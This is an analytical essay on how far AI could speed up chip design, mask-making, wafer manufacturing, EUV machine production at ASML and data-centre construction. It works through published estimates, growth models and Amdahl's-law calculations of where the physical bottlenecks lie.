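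This method works because Spike always gives the right answer within seconds. It is harder to apply to a large chip, where many blocks interact and nobody has a complete reference to compare against. VerCore's layout is 70 micrometres on each side, and a large AI chip of about 800 square millimetres has more than 100,000 times its area. The layout also relies on an academic model of a 7-nanometre process, and Kundu points out in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that nobody had manufactured the processor. Krishna and colleagues cite Amdahl's law as the reason an agent must handle every step up to tapeout.

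Redwood took under two weeks to design, but Architect Labs has not sent it for manufacturing, so its efficiency is a projection for a Samsung manufacturing process. Frostbite's baseline is a processor that carries out instructions in order, which is much easier to beat than today's best designs. According to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026), the agents could use ten of the 25 test programs to tune their designs. On the other 15, the advantage fell to 3.83 times, so most of the gain did not depend on tuning to the test programs.

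People had kept architecture for themselves, and Tom's Hardware still described it that way in September 2026, two months before Frostbite. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person set the goals, suggested features such as running instructions out of order, approved the work and decided when to stop. The agents did the detailed design and testing. The recorded work included 115 simulations, 40 FPGA builds and four runs on a circuit board, so physical trials were a small part of the effort.

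Lack of access to know-how may slow AI chip design more than the difficulty of the work. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia trains specialised models on its own circuit code and engineering documents, which outside software vendors cannot obtain. Investors are betting that outsiders can catch up. Elektroniktidningen reports that Ricursive Intelligence, founded by two of AlphaChip's developers, raised $335 million within months at a valuation of $4 billion. The company aims to automate the steps from synthesis, which turns circuit code into logic gates, to the final checks before tapeout.

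### What a nine-month chip design shows

Jalapeño is better evidence about speed because it is a working chip. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) credits AI with helping the team get from initial design to tapeout in nine months. Tom's Hardware gives 18–24 months as the usual time for designing a custom chip from scratch, so nine months would be half that time or less.

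The nine months cover only part of the project, though. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) counts them from the first circuit code. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024, which would reduce the saving to between two and eight months. Some of that saving may not come from AI, because OpenAI's partner Broadcom reuses tested circuits across the chips it designs for different customers.

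*OpenAI's Jalapeño* (Peddie, 2026) dates the tapeout, when the design was finished, to November 2025, and OpenAI plans to start deployment by the end of 2026. The whole project would therefore take about 29 months, 13 of them after tapeout. If AI had made the first 16 months instantaneous, the project would still take 13 months, which is about 2.2 times as fast (29/13).

Engineers also spend some of those 13 months on cognitive labour, such as writing *kernels*, the low-level programs that run a model efficiently on a particular chip. OpenAI reports that AI-written kernels for selected parts of one model ran 1.5–1.8 times as fast as versions by human experts, and that AI helped the team get three unplanned models running well within two months. Manufacturing the first chips and qualifying them for mass production are harder to speed up.

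On three openly available models, Jalapeño did 1.5–1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 at peak throughput, based on each chip's rated power. On one of them, DeepSeek R1, its lead narrowed from 1.7 to 1.5 times when the Nvidia chip drafted several words at once, which Jalapeño did not do. People chose an architecture dedicated to running language models, and that choice would probably have brought much of the improvement even with ordinary design tools, so these gains do not measure what AI added to the design.

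### Making the masks

Fabs print circuits by shining light through a patterned plate called a mask. The features are so small that the light blurs and distorts them, so engineers use software to alter the mask and make the printed shapes come out right. The software follows a set of rules and settings called a recipe. Each new manufacturing process, and each layer of the chip, needs its own recipe.

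Conventional optimisation software can tune only the settings that engineers chose in advance, but engineers often add new rules after they see where a pattern fails. *VPEvolve* (2026) gives a language model process manuals, layout analysis tools and feedback from commercial correction software so that it can write such rules itself. Its benchmark is based on an academic 45-nanometre process and allows ten software evaluations per case. It tests how well the model writes the rules, but not whether the finished mask prints properly in a fab.

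AI can also speed up the underlying calculations. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve made lithography simulations several times faster at Substrate, a chip-manufacturing startup. Substrate can now simulate much larger areas, and engineers can reject more bad mask designs before making the masks. They still have to print test patterns and measure them, because the simulation is only as accurate as the measurements used to calibrate it.

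### Why manufacturing needs so many trials

The rest of the process is a repeated cycle of depositing materials, etching them away, cleaning the wafer and printing the next pattern. In plasma etching, an ionised gas cuts narrow holes and trenches into the wafer. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (2025) lists some of the settings engineers control, including two power levels and pulse timing. They must find a combination that gives the right depth, speed and width without bowing the walls or wearing away the protective mask. Changing one setting usually affects several of these results.

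*DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems* reports that making a chip takes 1,000–2,000 steps at 16 nanometres and below, compared with 200–500 at 40 nanometres and above. If a chip goes through 1,500 steps and each succeeds 99.9% of the time, only 22% of the chips will work. At 99.99%, the yield rises to 86%. The steps also affect each other, so a small change early on can cause a defect hundreds of steps later.

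A wafer takes months to pass through all of this. Suppose a full run takes three months and engineers then spend one month analysing the results. Instant analysis would shorten each cycle from four months to three, so engineers would learn only a third faster. They can also test several variants in the same run or repeat a short sequence of steps without finishing the wafer. AI could plan these tests better, but the tests take up machines that could be making chips for sale.

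Some defects show up only when chips are made in large numbers. A wafer holds roughly 60 of the largest AI chips, so a standard batch of 25 wafers holds about 1,500. A fault that ruins one chip in 1,000 would appear once or twice in the batch, too rarely for anyone to trace the cause. Fifty such faults would ruin about 5% of the chips. Other problems, such as contamination or a machine drifting out of adjustment, develop only after weeks of continuous production.

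By learning more from each batch, AI might reduce the number of runs engineers need, though it could not shorten any single run. The *DML–LLM* paper estimates that the full record of one advanced batch, with its images, measurements and machine logs, can reach 300–800 gigabytes. Fabs used to keep only samples or summaries, which made it harder to trace defects. An AI system that could read the full record might find causes that engineers miss.

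### How far simulation can replace test wafers

*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) tested how well algorithms could replace engineers in developing an etching process. The team, from the equipment maker Lam Research, built a simulated etching machine on which engineers and optimisation algorithms competed to reach a target at the lowest cost. The engineers did better early on, when they had to find roughly the right settings, but the algorithms were more efficient at the end, when small adjustments had to bring every result within tight limits.

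Having an expert start the work and an algorithm finish it halved the cost compared with using human engineers alone. *Machine learning for advancing low-temperature plasma modeling and simulation* (2023) highlights that there was an ideal point for the handover. The algorithms did poorly at the start because they had no knowledge of plasma and very little data. Today's language models have been trained on the textbooks, so they may be able to do the expert's part as well. If so, AI would save more engineering time and perhaps more trials than the 2023 result suggests.

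However, the contest took place in a simulation, where the model is correct by definition, unlike on a real wafer. Design Conductor could check VerCore against Spike because people define what a processor should do, and a program can reproduce that definition exactly. No program can reproduce a wafer exactly. Engineers can simulate one etching step fairly well after calibrating the model with measurements, but errors build up over a thousand steps, and a simulation cannot include undiscovered sources of contamination.

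Simulation can replace many of the trials that engineers use to choose among known options. It is much less useful for finding unknown defects or proving that a process works in volume. Better physical models would extend what simulation can do, and AI could help build them, but it would need wafer data. It is hard to establish how much AI has already improved yield in working fabs, because chipmakers treat yield data as trade secrets.

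### Returns to chip research

Chip research has become far more labour-intensive. Moore's law is the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that keeping up this pace in 2014 took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Forethought is more optimistic. It estimates that each doubling of the inputs to hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of computation per dollar, well above the one doubling needed for progress to accelerate.

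Both findings can hold because Bloom and colleagues measure the research effort needed to keep the growth rate constant, while Forethought measures how much chips improved as that effort grew. Research effort rose 18-fold over 43 years, which is about 4.2 doublings. Doubling transistor density every two years over the same period gives 21.5 doublings, a several million-fold increase. That is about 5.1 doublings of density for each doubling of effort, close to Forethought's figure even though Forethought measures computation per dollar.

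A simple equation shows what this implies for automated research:

growth rate of A = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is chip performance, S is research effort and θ sets the scale. As in the software model, λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. β measures how much harder each further improvement becomes. A grows at a constant rate only if S rises fast enough to offset that difficulty, which means λ/β must equal the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of S. With growth rates of about 35% for A and 7% for S, the ratio is 5.

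With human researchers, S grew slowly and the growth rate of A stayed roughly constant. With AI researchers, S can grow as fast as A, because better chips can run more AI researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises whenever λ is greater than β. If λ is 1 and β is 0.2, each doubling of A takes 57% as long as the one before, so if the first takes two years, the second takes about 14 months and the third about eight.

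That calculation assumes that AI multiplies every input to research. Those inputs have included laboratories, prototype machines and test wafers as well as cognitive labour, and Forethought accepts that counting only cognitive labour would lower the return. If the elasticity of substitution between cognitive labour and the other inputs is 1, cognitive labour's weight in research must exceed one-fifth for progress to accelerate. If the elasticity is below 1, there is a limit to how much adding cognitive labour alone can speed up research.

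Progress is more likely to hit a ceiling in process research than in design. Designers mainly need computers to run simulations, and better chips provide more computing power. Process engineers need wafers and machines, which do not become more plentiful when chips improve. Past progress relied heavily on process research to shrink transistors, so the historical return to research may be higher than abundant cognitive labour alone could achieve.

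Past progress may also be a poor guide because transistors have become harder to shrink. *Semiconductors will see an end of history* notes that the transistors in TSMC's "2 nm" process are closer to 45 nanometres across, and that making them smaller increases current leakage. It expects chip progress to end in perhaps 30 years and AI design tools to provide one-time gains. Forethought estimates about a 65% chance that chip technology alone could sustain accelerating progress, assuming AI does all the cognitive work and regulation does not interfere. That seems high if test wafers stay scarce, since the return of five comes from a period when laboratories and equipment grew along with the number of researchers.

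### How much better chips could become

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) measures how much chips can still improve in calculations per joule. For today's type of chip, it uses Epoch AI's estimate of about 200-fold. Epoch AI derived this estimate by adding up the minimum energy lost to switching transistors, charging the wires between them, and leakage.

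A different kind of chip could go further, up to a limit set by physics. *Landauer's limit* is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. It allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. An 8-bit calculation takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, so it loses at least eight bits. Davidson and colleagues round this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps:

- maximum efficiency: 3 × 10^20 / 10 = 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule
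- efficiency today: about 10^13 calculations per joule
- room for improvement: about 3 million-fold, or 6.5 orders of magnitude

The starting point is about right. Jalapeño's specifications are 13.4 quadrillion 4-bit calculations per second at 700 watts, or 1.9 × 10^13 per joule. But the assumption of ten erasures per calculation is generous, because an ordinary 8-bit multiplier contains hundreds of logic gates, most of which discard information. With 300 erasures per calculation, the room for improvement shrinks to about five orders of magnitude. Reversible computing, which avoids discarding information, could in principle exceed Landauer's limit.

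Calculations per joule also don't account for moving data. OpenAI notes that memory speed limits a chip more than arithmetic does when it generates text word by word. A chip with 200 times the arithmetic efficiency would be much less than 200 times as useful for that work unless memory and networks also improved.

Even the smaller estimate leaves room for years of fast progress. If efficiency doubled every two years, a 200-fold gain would take about 15 years. In the example where each doubling takes 57% as long as the last, the same gain would take less than five years. The later doublings would each take weeks, which is less time than a fab needs to process a single wafer.

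## Building more chip factories and the machines inside them

A better chip design gets more compute out of each wafer. Making more wafers is slower, because the industry has to expand fabs, machine supply, memory and packaging together.

### What has to expand together

The core of a fab is its cleanroom, a hall with filtered, almost dust-free air. The chipmaker fills it with hundreds or thousands of machines, which account for most of the fab's cost, but can install them only once the cleanroom is ready. Dylan Patel says building a fab takes two to three years, whereas Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months. Once a fab is running, turning its chips into finished products adds a further delay. Epoch AI estimates that fabs make the logic chips about 16 weeks before the finished product ships, and that packaging follows about eight weeks after the chips are made, by which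 time the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) must be available.

The input that most limits AI chip production has changed from year to year. The same Epoch AI estimates show that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers, so packaging and memory held production back. Packaging is comparatively simple, and its capacity grew almost fivefold in two years, from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025.

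The shortage then moved to logic chips. All the main families of AI chips are switching to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, called N3, at about the same time. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, expected AI to take just under 60% of N3 wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TSMC planned to run its N3 lines above their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026 and to move some steps to other fabs. It could not install more machines because it had no free cleanroom space. Chiam and colleagues expected supply to fall short for two years.

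Packaging had not fully caught up by July 2026 either. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, reported that advanced wafers and CoWoS packaging were both still in short supply and that customers were turning to other manufacturers. Creative Strategies' *The GPU Tsunami* roughly estimates demand for leading-edge wafers at 110–120% of available capacity. That gap would close within a year or two if demand stopped growing, but demand has continued to grow.

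The memory shortage is harder to relieve than these figures suggest. HBM consists of stacked chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and each bit of HBM uses about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary DRAM. For the next generation, HBM4, the ratio approaches four. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in consumer device sales would free memory equal in bits to nearly 80% of the HBM that AI needs in 2026. But the freed wafers would yield only a third or a quarter as many bits of HBM, so they would cover perhaps 20–27% of that need.

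### How many EUV machines a gigawatt needs

Patel expects the bottleneck to move down the supply chain again by 2028 or 2029, to ASML's EUV machines. His argument starts from a one-gigawatt data centre running Nvidia's Rubin chips.

1. The chips need about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 wafers from the older 5-nanometre process and 170,000 DRAM wafers.
2. An N3 wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, so the N3 wafers alone need 1.1 million passes.
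3. The other wafers, at an average of about five passes each, bring the total to roughly 2 million.
4. A machine that prints 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes 75 × 8,760 × 0.9 passes a year, or about 590,000.
5. Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to 3.5.

Those machines do not wear out after the first gigawatt. They can supply another gigawatt of chips every year for a decade or more.

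Patel estimates that 250–300 EUV machines are already installed and expects about 700 by the end of 2030. If all 700 made AI chips, they could supply enough for 200 gigawatts a year. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants a gigawatt a week by then, which would require about 180 machines, about a quarter of them. Several other companies want similar amounts, and making chips for phones and ordinary computers also requires some of the machines.

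Patel estimates that the United States will add about 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026, a tenth of the 200 gigawatts that 700 EUV machines could supply. Additions would have to grow 1.8-fold every year to reach that level in 2030. EUV machines therefore limit continued fast growth late in the decade, but cleanrooms and memory matter more for the next two years.

### ASML's rising plans

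Patel made his forecast in March 2026, and ASML has since raised its plans repeatedly. In April, the company planned at least 60 machines for 2026 and thought it could build at least 80 in 2027 (MarketBeat, *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). In July, it raised this to about 65 machines in 2026 and 30% more capacity in 2027, and began investigating another 30% for 2028 (ASML, 2026). In October, it announced that these increases would not meet demand in either year. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said he was looking for ways to go beyond the second 30% (Jacob, *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years*, 2026).

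| Year | Patel's forecast, March 2026 | ASML's figures, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | | 44 shipped |
| 2026 | about 70 | about 65 |
| 2027 | 80 | about 85 |
| 2028 | | about 110, perhaps a dozen more |
| 2030 | just over 100 | none published |

The machine counts in the last column come from Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), and the possible extra dozen comes from Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026). These figures exclude High-NA machines, a newer type that prints even finer patterns, which ASML so far sells in very small numbers.

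ASML thus plans to pass Patel's figure for 2030, just over 100 machines, two years early. He had described that figure as the result of a very aggressive expansion, but after seven months of strong orders it looked cautious. On the July call, transcribed in Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Roger Dassen described the target of 85 as a balance between customer demand and what ASML was asking of itself and its suppliers. He said that if customers needed considerably more, the company would see what else it could do. A published production plan is therefore partly a forecast of demand, and a poor guide to the most that a factory could make.

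Evertiq's *ASLM plans to adjust capacity to meet future demand* reports that in November 2022 ASML planned to have capacity for 90 EUV machines a year by 2025–2026. It shipped 44 in 2025. CNA's *Chipmaking supplier ASML set to ride AI megadeals wave* reports that in July 2025 management was not sure revenue would grow the following year, because Samsung and Intel were weak customers. It is unclear how much of the planned capacity ASML had prepared, but its target for 2027 is still below the one it set in 2022. Some of the recent growth is therefore a return to an earlier plan, and it would be a mistake to project the 48% rise between 2025 and 2026 into the 2030s.

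Floor space is the next limit. Fouquet said in July that both 30% increases would fit into ASML's existing cleanrooms. To expand further, the company needs new ones. CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026) reports that it broke ground on a large expansion in Eindhoven in September, with the first phase due in 2029. Machines took 8–12 months to deliver in October 2025, and a year later Jacob gives a lead time of more than a year. Customers had booked nearly all of the expanded EUV capacity through 2027 by July 2026, according to Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*.

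The installed total changes slowly, even when yearly output changes a lot. If ASML builds 110 machines a year from 2028 to 2030, the world will have about 755 at the end of the decade, only 8% more than Patel expects. If output keeps rising by 30% a year, the total reaches about 865, enough for roughly 250 gigawatts a year by Patel's arithmetic. An AI-driven speed-up at ASML that began in 2028 would also raise the total slowly, since most of the machines printing chips in 2030 would have been installed before it began.

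### How AI compute outgrows the supply of wafers

The AI compute sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, but SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, projects that factory capacity for chips at 7 nanometres and below will grow only 14% a year. Improvements in chip performance per dollar and growth in spending explain the difference. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, so spending must grow by the remaining factor of 2.5/1.49, or about 1.7. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies is growing at the same rate, about 70% a year.

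Money buys chips only if there are wafers to make them from, however, and in physical terms the growth has three sources:

growth in AI compute = growth in leading-edge wafers × growth in AI's share of them × growth in compute per wafer

If compute per wafer improves as fast as compute per dollar, the equation becomes 2.5 = 1.14 × 1.47 × 1.49, and AI's share of wafers would have to rise by 47% a year. This figure is rough because prices can change while the wafer stays the same, but it is close to the rise of about 45% on the N3 process, from just under 60% to 86%. Chipmakers have been taking wafers from other products for some time. SemiAnalysis' *Apple-TSMC* reports that smartphones' share of TSMC's revenue fell from 46% to 29%, while the share of high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose from 36% to 58%.

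AI's share can't exceed 100%, so on N3 AI could gain at most another 16% after 2027, and only once. Patel argues that the whole industry has reached this limit and that no more capacity can be shifted from phones and PCs. But the Epoch AI estimate for 2025 suggests that AI's share still has room to grow, because a share that starts at 12% and grows by 47% a year takes five and a half years to reach 100%.

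The estimates differ mainly in what they count. Epoch AI includes only the AI chips of four designers and compares them with all wafers at 3–5 nanometres. Chiam and colleagues also include the processors and network chips in AI servers, and look only at the process that the newest AI chips use. Lines at 4 and 5 nanometres can still make AI chips, as they did for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so Patel's claim seems too strong for the industry as a whole, though it is nearly right for the newest chips. Even if phone production stopped, which nobody expects, phone makers' roughly 437,000 N3 wafers for 2026 would make about 8 gigawatts of Rubin chips, at 55,000 wafers per gigawatt. That is well under half of what the United States alone is adding this year.

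Once AI has taken all the wafer capacity it can from other products, the middle factor drops out of the equation. Compute sold would then grow 1.7-fold a year (1.14 × 1.49) and double every 16 months, instead of every nine as it does now. SEMI's projection of 14% annual growth in wafer capacity may be too low, since ASML's current plans would increase the number of installed EUV machines by about 25% a year in 2027 and 2028. If wafer capacity grew as fast, compute would grow almost 1.9-fold a year and double every 13 months. However, newer processes use more EUV passes per wafer, so wafer capacity will probably grow more slowly than the number of machines. At these rates, compute sales after three years would be five or six times today's, compared with 16 times on the present trend.

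Heavier spending would then increasingly raise prices, which is already happening in some parts of the market. Patel reports that AI companies have signed two- to three-year contracts for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, at up to $2.40 an hour, although it costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years. If there were enough new chips, one this old would have become cheaper to rent.

AI would have to prevent this slowdown. Better chip design could offset part of it. The remaining question is how much AI could add to the 14% or the 25%.

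### A Samsung engineer's estimate

An engineer who builds AI systems for a Samsung fab in the United States has estimated how quickly chip production would grow if AI could do all digital office work at ten times human speed. The engineer judges that AI would make the growth rate 20–30% higher. Capacity for advanced chips would then grow by 16.8–18.2% a year over the next two to three years, compared with SEMI's 14%. For chips of all kinds, growth would rise from 7% to between 8.4% and 9.1%.

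By this reasoning, AI would help a great deal with planning factories, tracing defects and training technicians, and engineering work would no longer be a constraint. But AI would do little to speed up the physical stages. Concrete takes around a month to reach full strength, and some faults in new equipment appear only after it has run for weeks or months. Assembling an EUV machine takes four to five months, or seven to nine including its installation in the fab. Engineers raising the yield of a new process would still have to wait months for each full run of wafers. The engineer thinks that even capable humanoid robots would change little, because production lines already run almost without people.

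This is one of the few estimates by someone who works on AI inside a fab, and the list of physical delays is hard to dispute. The 20–30% figure is much less well supported, because no calculation connects it to those delays. The engineer calls it a guess based on personal experience and on reading about how long fabs take to expand, and adds that much of the information needed for a better guess is confidential.

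The engineer also gives inconsistent figures for ASML's output of EUV machines, about 65 a quarter in some places and about 65 a year in others. The yearly figure is correct, since Tom's Hardware reports 17 sales in the third quarter of 2026. The error does not change the engineer's estimate, which does not depend on the number of machines. That is a weakness, because the argument treats EUV machines as a main constraint.

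If the estimate is right, AI would have a very small effect. After three years, advanced capacity would be 8–11% larger than without AI, and at its present rate of growth the industry adds that much AI compute in about five weeks. But the effect depends on the baseline, and ASML's orders have already pushed the growth of the EUV fleet well above 14% without AI that can do all office work. The engineer says it would be a reason to reconsider if AI raised the supply of EUV machines from 65 to more than 200 a year within two years. ASML expects to reach 110 in two years through orders and better use of its floor space. That is short of 200, but it shows that the supply of machines is less fixed than the estimate assumes.

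### Applying the time rule to a fab

Amdahl's law gives a more transparent estimate. Suppose a new fab takes 54 months from decision to full production, in line with Epoch AI's lead time of four to five years. The stage lengths below are illustrative. Construction takes two years, at the lower end of Patel's range. Suppose also that a quarter of the time spent improving yield goes to analysis and the rest to waiting for wafers.

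| Stage | Months today | With cognitive work ten times faster | With shorter physical stages as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site, design and planning | 12 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Building and cleanroom | 24 | 24 | 18 |
| Installing and testing machines | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Raising the yield | 12 | 9.3 | 4.7 |
| Total | 54 | 40.5 | 29.9 |

If AI only does the cognitive work faster, the project takes 40.5 months and the speed-up is 1.33. Infinitely fast cognitive work would raise this to just 1.38. The last column assumes that AI also saves a quarter of the construction time, by ordering parts earlier and avoiding rework, and halves the number of test runs. The speed-up is then 1.8. Most of the possible gain therefore depends on whether better planning shortens physical work, and there is little evidence on this from real fabs.

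Building each fab faster also speeds up capacity growth only temporarily. If chipmakers start the same number of fabs as before but finish each one 13.5 months earlier, capacity ends up about 16% higher than it would have been, assuming growth of 14% a year. For growth to stay faster, chipmakers would have to start more fabs each year or keep shortening lead times.

The calculation also partly explains why the Samsung engineer's figure is low. If a company decided to build a fab on the day such AI arrived, the fab would still take more than three years in the middle column, so it would add nothing in the first two to three years. In that window, AI could speed up only the projects already under way and the fabs already running. The estimate may be reasonable for that period but too low for a decade, because several rounds of faster construction could add up.

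### Getting more from the machines already in place

The quickest reply to the bottleneck argument doesn't involve new fabs. Patel assumes 75 wafers an hour, but according to Tom's Hardware, ASML's current leading machine is rated at 230, and a model due in early 2027 will reach 260. At 230 wafers an hour, a machine running 90% of the time would make 1.8 million passes a year, and a gigawatt would need 1.1 machines a year instead of 3.4.

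Rated speeds overstate production. ASML rates its machines at a standard dose of light, but many layers need more light, which takes longer. The installed fleet also includes many older, slower machines. Patel says he ignores improvements in speed to keep the calculation simple. Still, the gap between rated and actual speeds is large enough that closing a small part of it would matter. Raising the average from 75 to 100 wafers an hour across the roughly 340 machines installed by the end of 2026 would be equivalent to adding about 113 machines, slightly more than ASML plans to build in 2028.

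ASML already sells such upgrades. Dassen says many are mostly software, so customers benefit immediately and lose little machine time. Jacob reports that revenue from servicing and upgrading installed machines rose 19% in the third quarter. New machines are also getting faster. Dassen expects ASML to supply 30% more machines in 2027 than in 2026, but about 45% more wafer capacity, because the slowest model is going out of production. ASML has also demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source, which it expects will let machines process about 330 wafers an hour by 2031.

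Much of the work behind these gains is cognitive. Engineers write the control software, correct small alignment errors, predict which parts will fail and decide the order in which to process wafers. AI could plausibly do all of this better and sooner. Improving reliability would help less, because the machines already run 90% of the time and eliminating downtime would increase their running time by only 11%. A faster EUV machine also helps only if the etching and deposition machines around it can process the extra wafers. TSMC's N3 lines were due to run above their nominal capacity in late 2026, so they have little room for more.

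The industry's older production lines are another source of capacity. In the interview with Patel, Dwarkesh Patel suggests making AI chips on 7-nanometre lines, which can produce logic chips without EUV machines. He guesses that the world has about as much capacity at 7 nanometres as at 3, roughly 150,000 wafers a month, that each wafer would deliver half as much compute, and that this might add 50 or 100 gigawatts. His own figures imply less. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, 1.8 million N3 wafers a year correspond to 33 gigawatts, and the same number of 7-nanometre wafers would correspond to half that, or about 16.

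Dylan Patel thinks the loss per wafer would be well over half. Large models run on many chips at once, and data moves much more slowly between chips than within one, so smaller transistors help by fitting more of the work on a single chip. He cites a 20-fold difference between Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations when they run certain models at 100 words or word fragments a second, although a simple count of calculations suggests a two- or three-fold difference.

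That example also supports the case for using older production lines. Hopper and Blackwell use nearly the same manufacturing process, so most of the 20-fold gain came from design and networking, and AI-assisted designers could carry some of it over to a new 7-nanometre chip. Patel accepts this for some features, such as joining several chips in one package, but rules it out for others. He also grants that chipmakers may return to the old lines if compute becomes valuable enough to justify the extra cost and electricity. Memory is the larger obstacle. A chip from an old line needs as much HBM as a new one to run the same model, and DRAM wafers already account for nearly half of the EUV passes in Patel's calculation, which using old logic lines would not reduce.

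### Spending more and helping ASML's suppliers

AI companies could easily afford to pay for spare EUV machines and empty cleanrooms years in advance. The 3.5 EUV machines needed to make the chips for a gigawatt data centre cost about $1.2 billion by Patel's estimate, while the data centre itself costs about $50 billion. Doubling the price of the machines would add little more than 2% to the cost of the first gigawatt, and less if the machines go on to supply others. Spare machines and cleanrooms are scarce mainly because suppliers who remember past slumps have hesitated to build them.

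Higher spending has brought quick results where space already existed. It moved N3 wafers from phones to AI chips and helped raise ASML's yearly output from 44 machines to 65. Where there was no space, buyers have had to wait. TSMC kept its capital spending for 2026 at $60–64 billion, and in July it said it did not expect a shortage of equipment to constrain its plans, according to Khaleej Times. This is compatible with ASML's warning of a shortfall if TSMC's own cleanrooms are the tighter limit for now. A tenfold budget could pay for many cleanrooms to be built in parallel, but the first would still take about two years to open. Higher spending would therefore help little in 2027 but a lot in the 2030s.

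AI might also help ASML and its suppliers build machines faster. An EUV machine has four main parts: a light source, a stage that moves the patterned mask, a stage that moves the wafer, and the optics. The light source drops tiny beads of tin and hits each one three times with a laser to make it give off extreme ultraviolet light. About 18 curved mirrors, made mostly by the German company Zeiss, then guide the light to the wafer. Each mirror has many very thin layers, and a small flaw in any layer spoils the image. ASML assembles the machine, tests it, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and assembles it again.

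Patel thinks this chain is very hard to expand. He counts more than 10,000 suppliers and guesses that fewer than 1,000 people at Zeiss do the specialised work on the mirrors, many of them with skills that take years to learn. But Fouquet told investors in October that the supply chain, including Zeiss, was not limiting ASML. He had an obvious interest in reassuring them, but the same suppliers did support a 48% rise in output within a year. Neither statement is much evidence about whether the chain could support 200 or 300 machines a year, which nobody has tried to build.

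If ASML's own cleanrooms are the limit, faster assembly would raise output without a new building. A space where each machine takes four and a half months to complete produces 2.7 machines a year. Cutting the time to three and a half months raises that to 3.4, nearly 30% more. ASML intends to meet its targets partly by shortening assembly, and much of that work is scheduling, having each part ready on the right day and quickly finding out why a test has failed. AI that does cognitive work well could help with all of this within months, both at ASML and at its suppliers.

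The gain from AI shrinks as the machines spend less time waiting and more of the remaining time goes to physical work. Zeiss has to polish, coat and measure around 1,200 mirrors a year for 65 machines, and would need about 3,600 for 200. Better control software might reduce the number of mirrors that fail inspection and need rework, but tripling the output would still take more polishing and coating equipment, more cleanrooms to put it in, and people or robots able to run it.

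## Supplying electricity and building data centres

A finished AI chip can't be used until it is in a building that can power and cool it. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest AI data centre in November 2026 was the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Its computing hardware could draw about 1,037 megawatts, compared with 946 at xAI's Colossus 2 and 824 at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Cooling brings New Carlisle's total to roughly 1,200 megawatts and is left out of the other two figures as well. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

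The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If that continued, the largest site would reach about 3,600 megawatts in the spring of 2028. The largest one now under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should have about 2,260 megawatts by then. That points to slower growth, but builders could still start a larger site and finish it in time, because the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

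### From an empty site to a working data centre

A data centre developer needs land, a source of electricity, transformers to change the voltage, a building, a cooling system and servers. Most of the lead times below come from *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA). The figure for aircraft engines comes from a Rystad Energy analyst quoted in Xinhua's *美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈* (2026).

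| Item | Lead time | Main cause of the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | up to 5–10 years in many places | Network studies, then upgrades |
| Gas turbines | about 5 years or more | Full order books |
| Transformers | 2–3 years | Full order books |
| Data centre running on converted aircraft engines | about 2 years | Conversion and construction |
| Data centre building | 1–2 years | Construction, wiring and plumbing |

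Developers do most of these steps at the same time, so the site's opening date depends on the slowest one. If the building takes 18 months and the grid connection takes 60, an AI that halved the construction time would not make the site open any sooner.

Grid connections are slow partly because the grid operator first has to study each one. A new data centre or power plant changes how electricity flows through the whole network, and the study shows which lines and substations need upgrading. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres and that the problem is delivering it. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023.

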